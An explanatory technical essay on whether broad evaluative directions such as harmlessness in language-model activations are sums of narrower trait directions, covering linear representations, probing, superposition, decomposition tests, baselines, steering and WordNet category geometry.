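# Do Broad Evaluative Concepts in Language Models Break Down into Simpler Trait Directions?

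## Concepts as directions in a language model

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Many concepts appear to correspond to directions among those numbers. Shifting the numbers one way makes the output more French, and shifting them another way makes it more cheerful. Researchers have extracted such directions for narrow traits like honesty and for broad evaluative notions like harmlessness, but it is unclear how the two relate. A harmlessness direction might be roughly a weighted sum of honesty, non-manipulation and care, or it might be something else. This matters to anyone who wants to adjust or monitor a model through that direction, because if it is a sum, turning up harmlessness also turns up honesty, and a monitor for harmlessness also partly tracks honesty.

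### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the path through the layers the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so the stream at any point is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the value of this sum at one layer and one token. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

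The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no privileged meaning, because rotating the whole space and rotating the weights that act on it to match would produce exactly the same outputs. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space and pay little attention to individual coordinates.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis, in its usual form, holds that an activation is a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present:

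x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here x is the activation, a₁ is the vector for the first concept, z₁ is that concept's strength in the input, and m is the number of concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the formula with a headline about Novak Djokovic overwhelming Rafael Nadal to win Wimbledon. The activation would contain a vector for tennis, one for each player, one for a championship match, one for an event in England and one for a decisive victory. Unrelated concepts, such as cats or algebraic geometry, have strength zero and add nothing. The hypothesis is only about how the model stores these facts. Working out from the words that the victory was decisive may take a complicated, non-linear computation.

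The idea that concepts are directions grew out of work on word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender were a direction one could add and subtract. Such analogies hold less generally than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early test of them and under 30% on a larger one.

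Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the idea precise for modern models by separating three things people had meant by it. The first is that pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", all differ along the same line. The second is that a linear formula can predict the concept from the activation. The third is that adding a vector to the activation can change that concept in the output without changing others. They proved that the three notions coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles, and found supporting evidence in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Their proof covers only the final layer. As Lee and colleagues observe, experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for this.

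*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) at least partly explains why linear structure arises. It shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that next-token prediction and the bias of gradient descent (the standard training procedure) towards certain solutions together push the model towards representing concepts as directions.

The hypothesis that every concept is a direction is false, because some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is almost impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues argue that any such claim should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. In one of their examples, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations. A linear formula was right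 only 62–75% of the time when it classified pieces as black or white, but 99% of the time when it classified them as "my piece" or "your piece". The activations did encode the board, but in different terms from those first tried, and "harmless" and "honest" could be the wrong terms in the same way.

### Two ways to extract a direction

Both common methods begin with two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without, and record the model's activation on each.

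The difference-in-means method averages each set and subtracts:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the mean activation on examples with the concept and μ₀ the mean on examples without it. The other method trains a linear probe, usually a logistic regression, to tell the two sets apart:

p(concept | x) = σ(w · x + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, b is a constant, and the weight vector w is the concept's direction. Researchers usually rescale d and w to length 1, as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does.

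A made-up example in two dimensions shows how a difference in means and a probe can give different directions. Suppose two harmless prompts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmful prompts have (1, 1) and (3, 3). The means are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). A probe with no penalty on its weights learns the direction (1, −1). Along the probe direction, both harmless prompts score 2 and both harmful prompts score 0, so the two groups separate perfectly. Along (1, 0), the harmless prompts score 3 and 5 and the harmful prompts score 1 and 3, so one harmless prompt and one harmful prompt tie at 3.

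Neither method has made a mistake. The four points are sums of two concepts: harmlessness, with vector (1, 0) and strength 2 or 0, and formality, with vector (1, 1) and strength 1 or 3. The difference in means recovers the vector that the model adds when a prompt is harmless. The probe recovers the vector that reads harmlessness off while ignoring formality, which it can do because (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the representation vector and the probe vector of a concept, and note that confusion between them has led people to argue over which one is the "true" direction. (What the disagreement does in practice comes up again with steering.)

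Formality cancelled out in the example because each set contained one formal and one informal prompt. Suppose the only harmless prompt were the formal one, (5, 3), and the only harmful prompt were the informal one, (1, 1). The difference would be (4, 2), which equals 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1), so the "harmlessness" direction would give formality the same weight as harmlessness. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*: if activations are sums of concept vectors, the difference in means is a weighted sum of those vectors, and each weight is the gap in that concept's average strength between the two sets.

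A difference-in-means direction for harmlessness combines whatever differs on average between the harmless and harmful examples. It may contain honesty because the model builds harmlessness partly out of honesty, or only because whoever wrote the examples made the harmless ones more honest. Probes have a similar problem. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to detect text about men. Such directions can fail when the data change. Karlekar and colleagues study harmful requests that are either asked outright or framed as role-play and hypotheticals, and argue that a direction fitted to both styles can capture the difference between them along with the concept. They also think some failures occur because the model encodes the same concept somewhat differently in different contexts. If so, there may be no single harmlessness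 direction to break down.

### Cosine similarity and steering

Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The two harmlessness directions in the example, (1, 0) and (1, −1), have a cosine of 0.71.

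Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs, x → x + αd, and observing how the output changes. It tests whether the model uses the information about a concept, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activation.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used both tools to study validity and plausibility. Language models, like people, are more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is true. The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms that varied validity and the truth of the conclusion separately, and computed difference-in-means directions for "valid" and for "plausible" (true in the real world). In two Qwen models, the average cosine between these directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, an angle of 50 to 58 degrees. The validity direction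 had a cosine of only 0.10 to 0.13 with a control concept about word categories, and −0.12 to −0.17 with harmlessness. Adding either the validity or the plausibility direction flipped the models' judgements of the other concept.

So two directions with a cosine of about 0.6 can have real cross-effects on behaviour, but the cosine doesn't show what kind of relation the concepts have. Neither validity nor plausibility is part of the other, for example. And because a cosine is symmetric, it can't show which of two concepts is part of the other.

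A more basic worry about cosines is that the training objective fixes a model's final-layer geometry only up to an invertible linear transformation, as Park and colleagues show. In the two-dimensional example, harmlessness (1, 0) and formality (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If we replace every point (x, y) with (x − y, y) and adjust the weights that read the activation to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same, but the two vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. Park and colleagues therefore propose a different measure of angle, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles.

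Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent leaves independent concepts nearly at right angles in the usual geometry, so ordinary cosines may be less arbitrary than they seem. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random vectors are also nearly at right angles, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence that two concepts are independent.

### Superposition

A model needs to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, but a space can contain only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. In superposition, the model represents the additional concepts by using directions that overlap slightly, which causes some errors.

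*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. In one experiment, a network was trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Each direction in a regular pentagon has a cosine of 0.31 with its neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so an active feature distorts the readings of the others. This error, called interference, does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

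The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a larger space can hold far more of them than a plane. Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions a model needs if it must also be able to read each concept with a linear formula. They proved that a number proportional to k² log m is enough to store m concepts of which at most k are active at once, and that the number cannot be much smaller. The required number of dimensions therefore grows slowly with the number of concepts stored but much faster with the number active at once.

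Two directions can overlap even when their concepts are unrelated. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never appear in the same text, so a model can reuse the same dimensions for both and use context to tell them apart. The paper contrasts this incidental overlap with structural overlap, in which related concepts share dimensions because their relation matters, as "rock", "paper" and "scissors" might. A modest cosine between harmlessness and non-manipulation could reflect either kind. Incidental overlaps also add up, so a long enough list of unrelated directions will reproduce part of any target. A test of decomposition therefore needs a baseline.

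### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers have argued for decades about how broad and narrow evaluative concepts are related. They call "good", "bad" and "right" thin because these words do little besides evaluate, and they call "honest" and "cruel" thick because these words also describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists kind, courageous, tactful, selfish and boorish among its examples. Harmlessness falls somewhere between thin and thick, since it has some descriptive content but covers many kinds of conduct. Decomposition looks plausible because thin concepts seem to need more specific content. When people learn that someone is good, they usually also learn something specific, such as that she kept a promise or told an unwelcome truth, and "good" appears alongside such details in the human writing used to train a model.

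There are also reasons to expect this decomposition to fail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* covers several. Many philosophers think that the evaluative force of a thick concept shifts with context. Rudeness is usually bad, but it is sometimes neutral or even called for, and a sum with fixed weights can't capture that. The cases a thick concept covers may also have no common shape. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt or to leave a person off a party's guest list by oversight, while a painful spinal tap is not cruel, and it is hard to state what unites the cruel cases without using the word "cruel". If the same is true of "bad", any list of traits will miss some of what counts as bad. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas propose that brutal stands to bad as red stands to coloured. "Coloured"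 is not the sum of red, yellow and blue, and a general evaluative concept likewise need not be the sum of its instances. The analogy is imperfect, since an act can be both selfish and brutal while a surface can't be both red and yellow all over.

### Three rival answers

On the first answer, a broad direction such as harmlessness is a weighted sum of the model's directions for narrower traits such as honesty, non-manipulation and care, with little or nothing left over. The traits need not resemble one another, and "harmlessness" would be a convenient name for the mixture. Elhage and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they regard "cat" and "car" as features of an image but "cat plus car" as only a mixture of them.

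The *shared component* answer is instead that the narrower directions all contain the broad one. Honesty would be general goodness plus something about truth, and kindness would be general goodness plus something about other people's feelings. Some philosophers analyse thick concepts this way, as a thin evaluation combined with a description. The arrangement is also possible in a model. Garg and colleagues construct concept vectors that all include one common vector, strongly enough that any two of them point in nearly the same direction, and show that linear probes can still read each concept separately. Their common vector is only a mathematical device, though in a language model such a vector might represent approval.

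Or the broad direction may have content that no combination of the traits reproduces. A model could learn harmlessness as a separate concept, from text about safety or from training to refuse certain requests, and store it alongside honesty and care. Peng and colleagues allow for this in their theory, where a general concept and its special cases can both be basic.

These answers can each be partly right, for different concepts or for the same one. The first two are also easy to confuse. If every trait contains the same general goodness, averaging the traits will cancel out what is particular to each and leave the goodness. A weighted sum of the traits will then closely match the broad direction, even though the broad direction is not made up of those traits.

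## How to test whether a broad direction is a sum of narrower ones

### Explained share and remainder

Take a direction b for a broad concept such as harmlessness and directions t₁, …, tₖ for k traits, all of length 1. It is always possible to write

b = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₖtₖ + r

where the w's are weights and r is whatever the weighted sum leaves out. The usual choice is the set of weights that makes the remainder r as short as possible, which is ordinary least squares. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) splits vectors that represent tasks into two named components and a remainder in this way, with a small penalty on large weights.

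With least-squares weights, the weighted sum is the projection of b onto the span of the traits (the set of all vectors that weighted sums of the traits can reach), and r is at right angles to every trait. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

1 = ‖b‖² = ‖w₁t₁ + … + wₖtₖ‖² + ‖r‖²

The first term on the right is the explained share, the fraction of b's squared length that lies in the span. A share of 1 means the traits reproduce b exactly, and a share of 0 means b is at right angles to all of them. If the traits are at right angles to one another, the share is the sum of their squared cosines with b. If they overlap, that sum counts the overlap more than once. For example, if two identical traits each have a cosine of 0.5 with b, their squared cosines add up to 0.5, but the explained share is only 0.25.

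The weights matter as well as the share. Least squares allows negative weights, so b could lie in the span of honesty and care because it equals honesty minus care. That would not show that harmlessness consists of honesty and care.

Even traits unrelated to b explain a little of it. Suppose b is a random unit vector in d dimensions, and the axes are chosen so that the first k span the traits. The squared coordinates of b add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. (*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this symmetry argument for a 384-dimensional space.) The first k coordinates therefore account for k/d of the squared length on average. For six traits in a model with 2,048 dimensions, this is 6/2048, or about 0.003.

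### Two toy models

In the first toy model, the broad concept really is a sum. Six traits are at right angles to one another, and b is their sum, rescaled to length 1:

b = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₆)/√6

The cosine of each trait with b is 1/√6, or 0.41. The six squared cosines are 1/6 each, so the explained share is 1.

In the second, the broad concept is only what the traits have in common. Let g be a direction for general goodness and u₁, …, u₆ directions for what is distinctive about each trait, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Each trait is a mixture:

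tᵢ = √c g + √(1 − c) uᵢ

The cosine between any two traits is then c, because g is all they share. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.26 among six moral directions in a small model, so we set c to 0.26. The broad direction b is g, so its cosine with each trait is √0.26, or 0.51.

To find the explained share, note that g stands in the same relation to every trait, so the best weights are all equal and the projection of g lies along the sum s = t₁ + … + tₖ. Adding up the mixtures gives

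s = k√c g + √(1 − c) (u₁ + … + uₖ)

The dot product of g with s is k√c. The squared length of s is k²c + k(1 − c), which equals k(1 + (k − 1)c). The explained share is the squared cosine between g and s:

(k√c)² / [k(1 + (k − 1)c)] = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With k = 6 and c = 0.26, this is 1.56/2.30, or 0.68.

| | Sum model | Shared-component model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two traits | 0 | 0.26 |
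| Cosine of each trait with b | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Explained share | 1 | 0.68 |

So six traits can explain two-thirds of a broad direction that contains nothing distinctive about any of them. The explained share also rises with the number of traits, because averaging more traits cancels more of what is distinctive about each. Twenty traits of the same kind would explain 0.88 of b, and 100 would explain 0.97. A high explained share therefore doesn't show that the traits' distinctive content adds up to the broad concept.

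The remainder can also wrongly suggest that b has content of its own. In the shared-component model with six traits, it holds 0.32 of b's squared length even though every trait contains b. Adding traits helps to distinguish the two cases, because the remainder shrinks towards zero if b is only a shared component. If b has content that no trait has, the remainder stops shrinking once only that content is left, at least while the list of traits is short compared with the number of dimensions.

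### Tests that separate the models

The easiest test is to measure the cosines between the traits. Cosines near zero rule out a large shared component. Positive cosines suggest one, but b could still be a sum of overlapping traits. If b were the rescaled sum of the six overlapping traits above, its explained share would be 1 and its cosine with each trait would be 0.62.

A single dominant axis among the traits adds no evidence beyond their average pairwise cosine. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction that captures the most of their combined squared length. When k vectors all have pairwise cosine c, it captures (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of the total. Reblitz-Richardson checked this formula on three sets of six directions, and the predicted and measured values agreed to within 0.01.

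A more informative test is to remove the shared component g from the broad direction b and from every trait direction, and then check whether what remains of b is related to what remains of the traits. If b is just the shared component, nothing remains of it. If b is a sum of the overlapping traits, 32% of its squared length remains, and this remainder has a cosine of 0.41 with the remainder of each trait.

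The estimate of g has to come from many evaluative traits that are not candidate parts of b. If it came from the average of the six candidate traits, the test couldn't tell the models apart, because removing that average from b would leave nothing related to the traits in either model. In the sum model, the average points along b, so removing it deletes b. In the shared-component model, removing it leaves only the remainder, which is at right angles to every trait. With six other traits, the estimate would leave 0.32 of b's squared length in the shared-component model, exactly as much as in the overlapping sum, but with 100 it would leave only 0.03.

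Removing a direction also has side effects in real models. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a speech model, removing the direction shared by four emotions moved the cosine between angry and happy from 0.69 to −0.56. Some of that shift is arithmetic, because only three of the four emotions contained much of the shared direction, and three vectors of equal length that sum to zero must have an average pairwise cosine of −0.5. But after the removal, the "angry" direction also no longer made speech sound angry. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), steering likewise became much weaker when personality directions were made perpendicular to one another.

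A shared component is not always evaluative. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) studied traits such as loving a particular animal and found that 77–95% of the reproducible shift in the model's internal state was common to all of them. Loving, hating and merely thinking about the same target produced shifts with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.89, so the common part reflected attention to the target much more than approval of it.

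A third test is to delete one trait from b, for example by subtracting its component along honesty to get b − (b · t₁)t₁. If b is a sum of traits at right angles, steering with this vector should lose its effect on honesty and keep its effects on the other five traits. In the shared-component model, the same deletion cuts b's dot product with every other trait by 26% and leaves a negative component along honesty's distinctive part, u₁. The dot products also fall by 26% if b is a sum of overlapping traits, so deleting only u₁ is a cleaner test. That should remove something from either kind of sum and nothing from a pure shared component.

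Changing one trait normally changes correlated traits somewhat. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model towards nervousness raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4, or 18% as much. In a deletion test, side effects of this size should not by themselves be taken as evidence that the broad direction isn't a sum of narrower ones.

Deleting traits one at a time can miss content that is spread across several directions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) deleted twelve directions for shortcuts, such as cues about quantity, from vectors that steer risk-taking. A vector built from task instructions kept 32% of its effect on behaviour, and one built from the model's own choices kept 74%. Some of the study's effects survived when each family of directions was deleted separately but depended on the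 families' combined span, so a test should also delete related traits together.

### Baselines

Random directions are a very weak baseline. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on moral dilemmas that each set two moral foundations against each other, and computed how much of each dilemma direction lay in the span of its two foundations. The average was 0.118 at each dilemma's best layer, more than a hundred times the 2/2048 expected from two random directions. But two foundations that the dilemma did not involve explained 0.044, so the fair comparison gives a ratio of only 2.7. The equivalent baseline for harmlessness would use good traits that nobody thinks are part of it, such as punctuality or wit.

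Another control repeats the whole procedure with concepts that are not evaluative. Reblitz-Richardson built directions for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and topic, with the same number of examples and the same kind of probe. Their average cosine was 0.013, so the method doesn't by itself produce overlap. But when he contrasted six non-moral concepts with one common set of 40 neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. If the directions are differences in means, μᵢ − μ₀, with the same μ₀, they all contain −μ₀, and that alone can make them look related. The six concepts included sentiment, but he did not test a full set of emotional, non-moral concepts, which would be needed to tell moral content from emotional content.

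The k/d formula wrongly treats all directions as equally likely. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes this with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. At the token just before the reply, this ratio was only about 9 to 15 in four chat models with thousands of dimensions. If activations fill 15 dimensions, a three-dimensional subspace captures about 3/15, or 0.2, of a typical direction's squared length, which is hundreds of times the k/d value.

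At that token, the subspace test stopped working in one model. When he projected held-out moral directions onto the span of the other moral directions, the projections were 0.40 to 0.47 times as long as the originals, below the 0.56 threshold for the top 5% of random directions. Since known moral directions failed the test, a low score for another direction would not have shown that it lacked moral content. A test of harmlessness also needs a positive control, a direction that should score high.

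Random directions for a baseline should therefore vary in the same way as the activations do. This baseline can still fail when a few coordinates dominate. In a Qwen model, one coordinate held 59% of the variance, and the threshold for random directions reached 0.92, which left almost no room above it for a real effect. Rescaling each coordinate by its standard deviation largely fixes this. A baseline should also include the spread of chance scores, not just their average. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows for a related measure that chance scores vary more when a model's sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, and that their spread shrinks with the square root of the number of directions tested.

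### The noise ceiling

Researchers estimate directions from a limited number of examples, so a second set of examples would give a somewhat different direction. Suppose two independent estimates of harmlessness have a cosine of 0.8. The share of one explained by the other is 0.8², or 0.64, so a share of 0.6 from a list of traits is close to the highest one could expect.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much data is needed to get a stable direction. The researchers had language models write matched pairs of stories for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, then computed differences in means in three model families. The figures below are medians over the concept pairs.

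| Stories on each side | Cosine between two independent estimates | Share one estimate explains of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.15–0.22 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.83–0.86 |
| 500 | 0.994–0.995 | 0.99 |

With eight stories on each side, the directions already ranked a randomly chosen new story with the concept above one with its opposite 81–93% of the time. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe's direction is stable enough to decompose. The directions for truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% to stabilize in every model, and a test of harmlessness would use traits like these.

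More data from the same source doesn't remove every kind of error. Scherbakov and colleagues also compared directions from stories by two different language models. The median cosine was about 0.87, although each direction classified the other model's stories almost perfectly. A realistic ceiling for the cosine should come from a second dataset built in a different way. Reblitz-Richardson required moral directions to reach a cosine of 0.8, which is easier than it sounds because he compared directions from resampled data with the direction from the full data, and the resampled and full datasets share many examples.

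Noise also pulls measured cosines towards zero. If the noise in two estimates is independent, the measured cosine is roughly the true cosine multiplied by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the cosines between independent estimates of each direction. If both are 0.8, a true cosine of 0.51 would be measured as about 0.41. A trait's cosine with b is 0.51 in the shared-component model and 0.41 in the sum model, so noise alone could make the shared-component model look like the sum model.

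The remainder also needs a noise check, because a remainder that changes completely with new examples is only estimation error. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) tests remainders in image-and-text models. It takes the vector for a phrase such as "not a cat", removes the component along "cat", and tests whether what remains is meaningful. The remainders for different nouns pointed in similar directions, which random vectors would not. Swapping remainders between nouns cut a score of how well they captured the phrase from 0.65 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so they also contained information specific to each noun. For harmlessness, one could compute the remainder separately on two datasets and check whether the two remainders agree and still distinguish harmless from harmful text.

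### Subspaces that are too large

A large enough set of directions will explain almost anything. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran into this problem in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* when he tried to define a moral subspace in a 4,096-dimensional model. One option was to keep enough directions to cover 90% of the variance in the differences between matched moral and neutral texts, which took 385 directions.

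He then projected other directions onto this subspace. The direction for refusing requests kept 0.7 to 0.8 of its length, and so did a direction for the model's persona and random directions. In squared length, this is an explained share of about 0.5 to 0.64. The differences between paired texts covered much of what varies in any text, so the overlap with the refusal direction is not evidence that refusal is largely moral. He used three directions instead, one from each of three moral datasets.

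The k/d formula would not have revealed the problem, because it gives 385/4096, or 0.09, as the share expected by chance, and refusal's share was at least five times that. His random directions presumably scored much higher than the formula predicts because they followed the uneven spread of the activations. A list of several hundred traits could fail in the same way. It is safer to fix a short list in advance and compare it with lists of mismatched traits of the same length.

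### Geometric and causal tests

Explained shares and cosines are geometric tests that only compare directions, while steering is a causal test. The natural comparison is between the model's outputs when steered with b, with the weighted sum w₁t₁ + … + wₖtₖ and with r, all at the same strength. If the model responds roughly linearly to small changes, the effect of b is the effect of the sum plus the effect of r. So if the traits account for harmlessness, the sum should have nearly the same effect as b, and r should have little effect. The comparison should cover many behaviours, because two vectors can prevent harmful answers equally well while one also makes the model evasive.

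Causal tests also need baselines. Reblitz-Richardson describes an experiment on a Llama model in which adding a harmfulness direction seemed to flip 23% of replies between compliance and refusal. In a later test with random vectors of the same length as a control, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while random vectors flipped as many as 61% at one strength and 83% at a higher one. Large random pushes can disrupt a model enough to change its answers. Deleting a random direction, however, does almost nothing, so it is a weak baseline for deletion tests. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that deleting a concept's direction removed 66% of the separation between examples on average, while deleting random directions removed only about the 1/d expected by chance. Deleting the direction for a mismatched trait is a harder and more useful comparison.

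A direction can have a high explained share but reproduce little of a concept's effect on the model's behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of requests that called for opposite moral judgements, copied part of the activation from one to the other, and compared the effect on the model's moral judgement with that of copying the whole activation. One direction captured 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, but copying only that direction reproduced 5% of the full effect. Sixteen directions captured 99% of the difference and reproduced 66% of the effect.

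*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found smaller mismatches after removing what three empathy directions had in common. The directions kept 86% to 95% of their length, but their steering effects ranged from 50% to 131% of the original effects.

Different directions can also produce similar behaviour. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) extracted two vectors for each of five traits, one as a difference in means and one as the main direction of variation in the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either gave similar scores for the trait. They attribute this to later layers ignoring many directions, so a vector can gain or lose components along those directions without any visible effect. However, similar scores are informative only if both vectors move the model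 well away from its unsteered behaviour.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) accepts this limit. It splits steering vectors into parts and claims that the parts have distinct effects on behaviour, but not that they are at right angles. The same distinction applies to harmlessness. If a weighted sum of the honesty, non-manipulation and care directions steers a model just as the harmlessness direction b does, one can use the sum in place of b for steering. That wouldn't show that the model stores harmlessness as that sum, and a monitor that reads b from the activations could still respond to things that the sum misses.

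## Ordinary categories such as animals and dogs

Animals, mammals and dogs make a good calibration case because everyone knows that every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. If we can tell from geometry that one concept is part of another, we should be able to do so here.

### A category as a vector

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what this geometry should look like at a model's final layer. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an output vector there, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the current activation. The difference between two tokens' scores is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. A category is a set of tokens, and one category falls under another if all its tokens are also in the other's set.

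They require that adding an animal vector to the activation make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two animal words. If it raised the odds of "dog" relative to "parrot", it would partly be a mammal vector. They prove that every animal word must then have the same dot product with the vector, while all other words have a dot product of zero, given a suitable choice of origin. The shared value gives the category a length as well as a direction.

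Suppose all mammal words have the output vector (1, 1), all bird words (1, −1) and all non-animal words (0, 0). The vector (1, 0) works for "animal" because its dot product is 1 with mammal and bird words and 0 with non-animal words. The vector (1, 1) works for "mammal" because its dot product is 2 with mammal words and 0 with bird and non-animal words.

The step from parent to child is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is at right angles to the parent. Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The step separates mammals from other animals, and adding the animal vector must not change the odds between those two groups. In the example, adding it raises the scores of mammals and birds by 1 each, so the odds between them stay the same.

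Sibling categories should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If mammals, birds and fish lay on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, any push that favoured fish over birds would also favour birds over mammals. If they instead form a triangle, with mammals at (0, 0), birds at (1, 0) and fish at (0, 1), a push along (0, 1) raises only fish.

The right angle between parent and step depends on the vectors' lengths. If we rescale the mammal vector to length 1, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the step from "animal" becomes (−0.29, 0.71), which is no longer at right angles to the animal vector (1, 0). Researchers usually rescale directions for traits such as honesty, so we can't check this prediction on them without the original lengths.

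### Tests on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from it, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small model with 2,048 dimensions. They fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The difference between a child category's vector and its parent's vector was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, with a cosine close to 0. Results were similar in LLaMA-3-8B.

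They also calculated how adding a parent-level direction changes the model's scores. The direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It barely changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words on average (−0.06), but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds between individual pairs of words often changed by a factor of three or more.

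*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that nonsense categories, and even random output vectors from an untrained model, produce the same right angles and simplices. The objection is convincing for simplices because almost any small set of vectors in 2,048 dimensions forms one.

It also has force for right angles. Take three unrelated words with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and declare them a category whose vector is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The step from the average to the first word is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its dot product with the average is 0. The right angle appears although the words have nothing in common. (The post uses the plain sum of the words in its own example, but the result needs the average.)

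Kiho Park replied that the team had since added controls for this. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the right angles remained as long as every word in a child category also counted towards its parent. When they then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. The cosines between sibling categories are a simpler check, and they are better evidence than the right angles on whether child categories share a component. They were positive for real categories and near zero for shuffled ones.

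Using the post's own word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, which the post had also presented as at right angles (a cosine of 0). Opposites can overlap, in this case presumably because both are emotions.

The right angles appear only after whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, the cosines between steps and parents are not close to zero.

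### Other layers and longer names

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same relations at every layer of 19 language models and 25 image models. It represented each category by the average activation of its members, reduced the activations to 500 dimensions and whitened them. The figures below are averages over layers and WordNet pairs. The second row replaces the parent with a random unrelated category.

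| Reference category | Child and reference | Step to child and reference | Steps to two siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Random | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |

The random row is less informative than it looks, because subtracting an unrelated vector of equal length from the child always gives a cosine of −0.71 with that vector, and two steps that subtract the same vector will resemble each other. The control does show that the zero in the first row isn't just what any two vectors in a large space would give.

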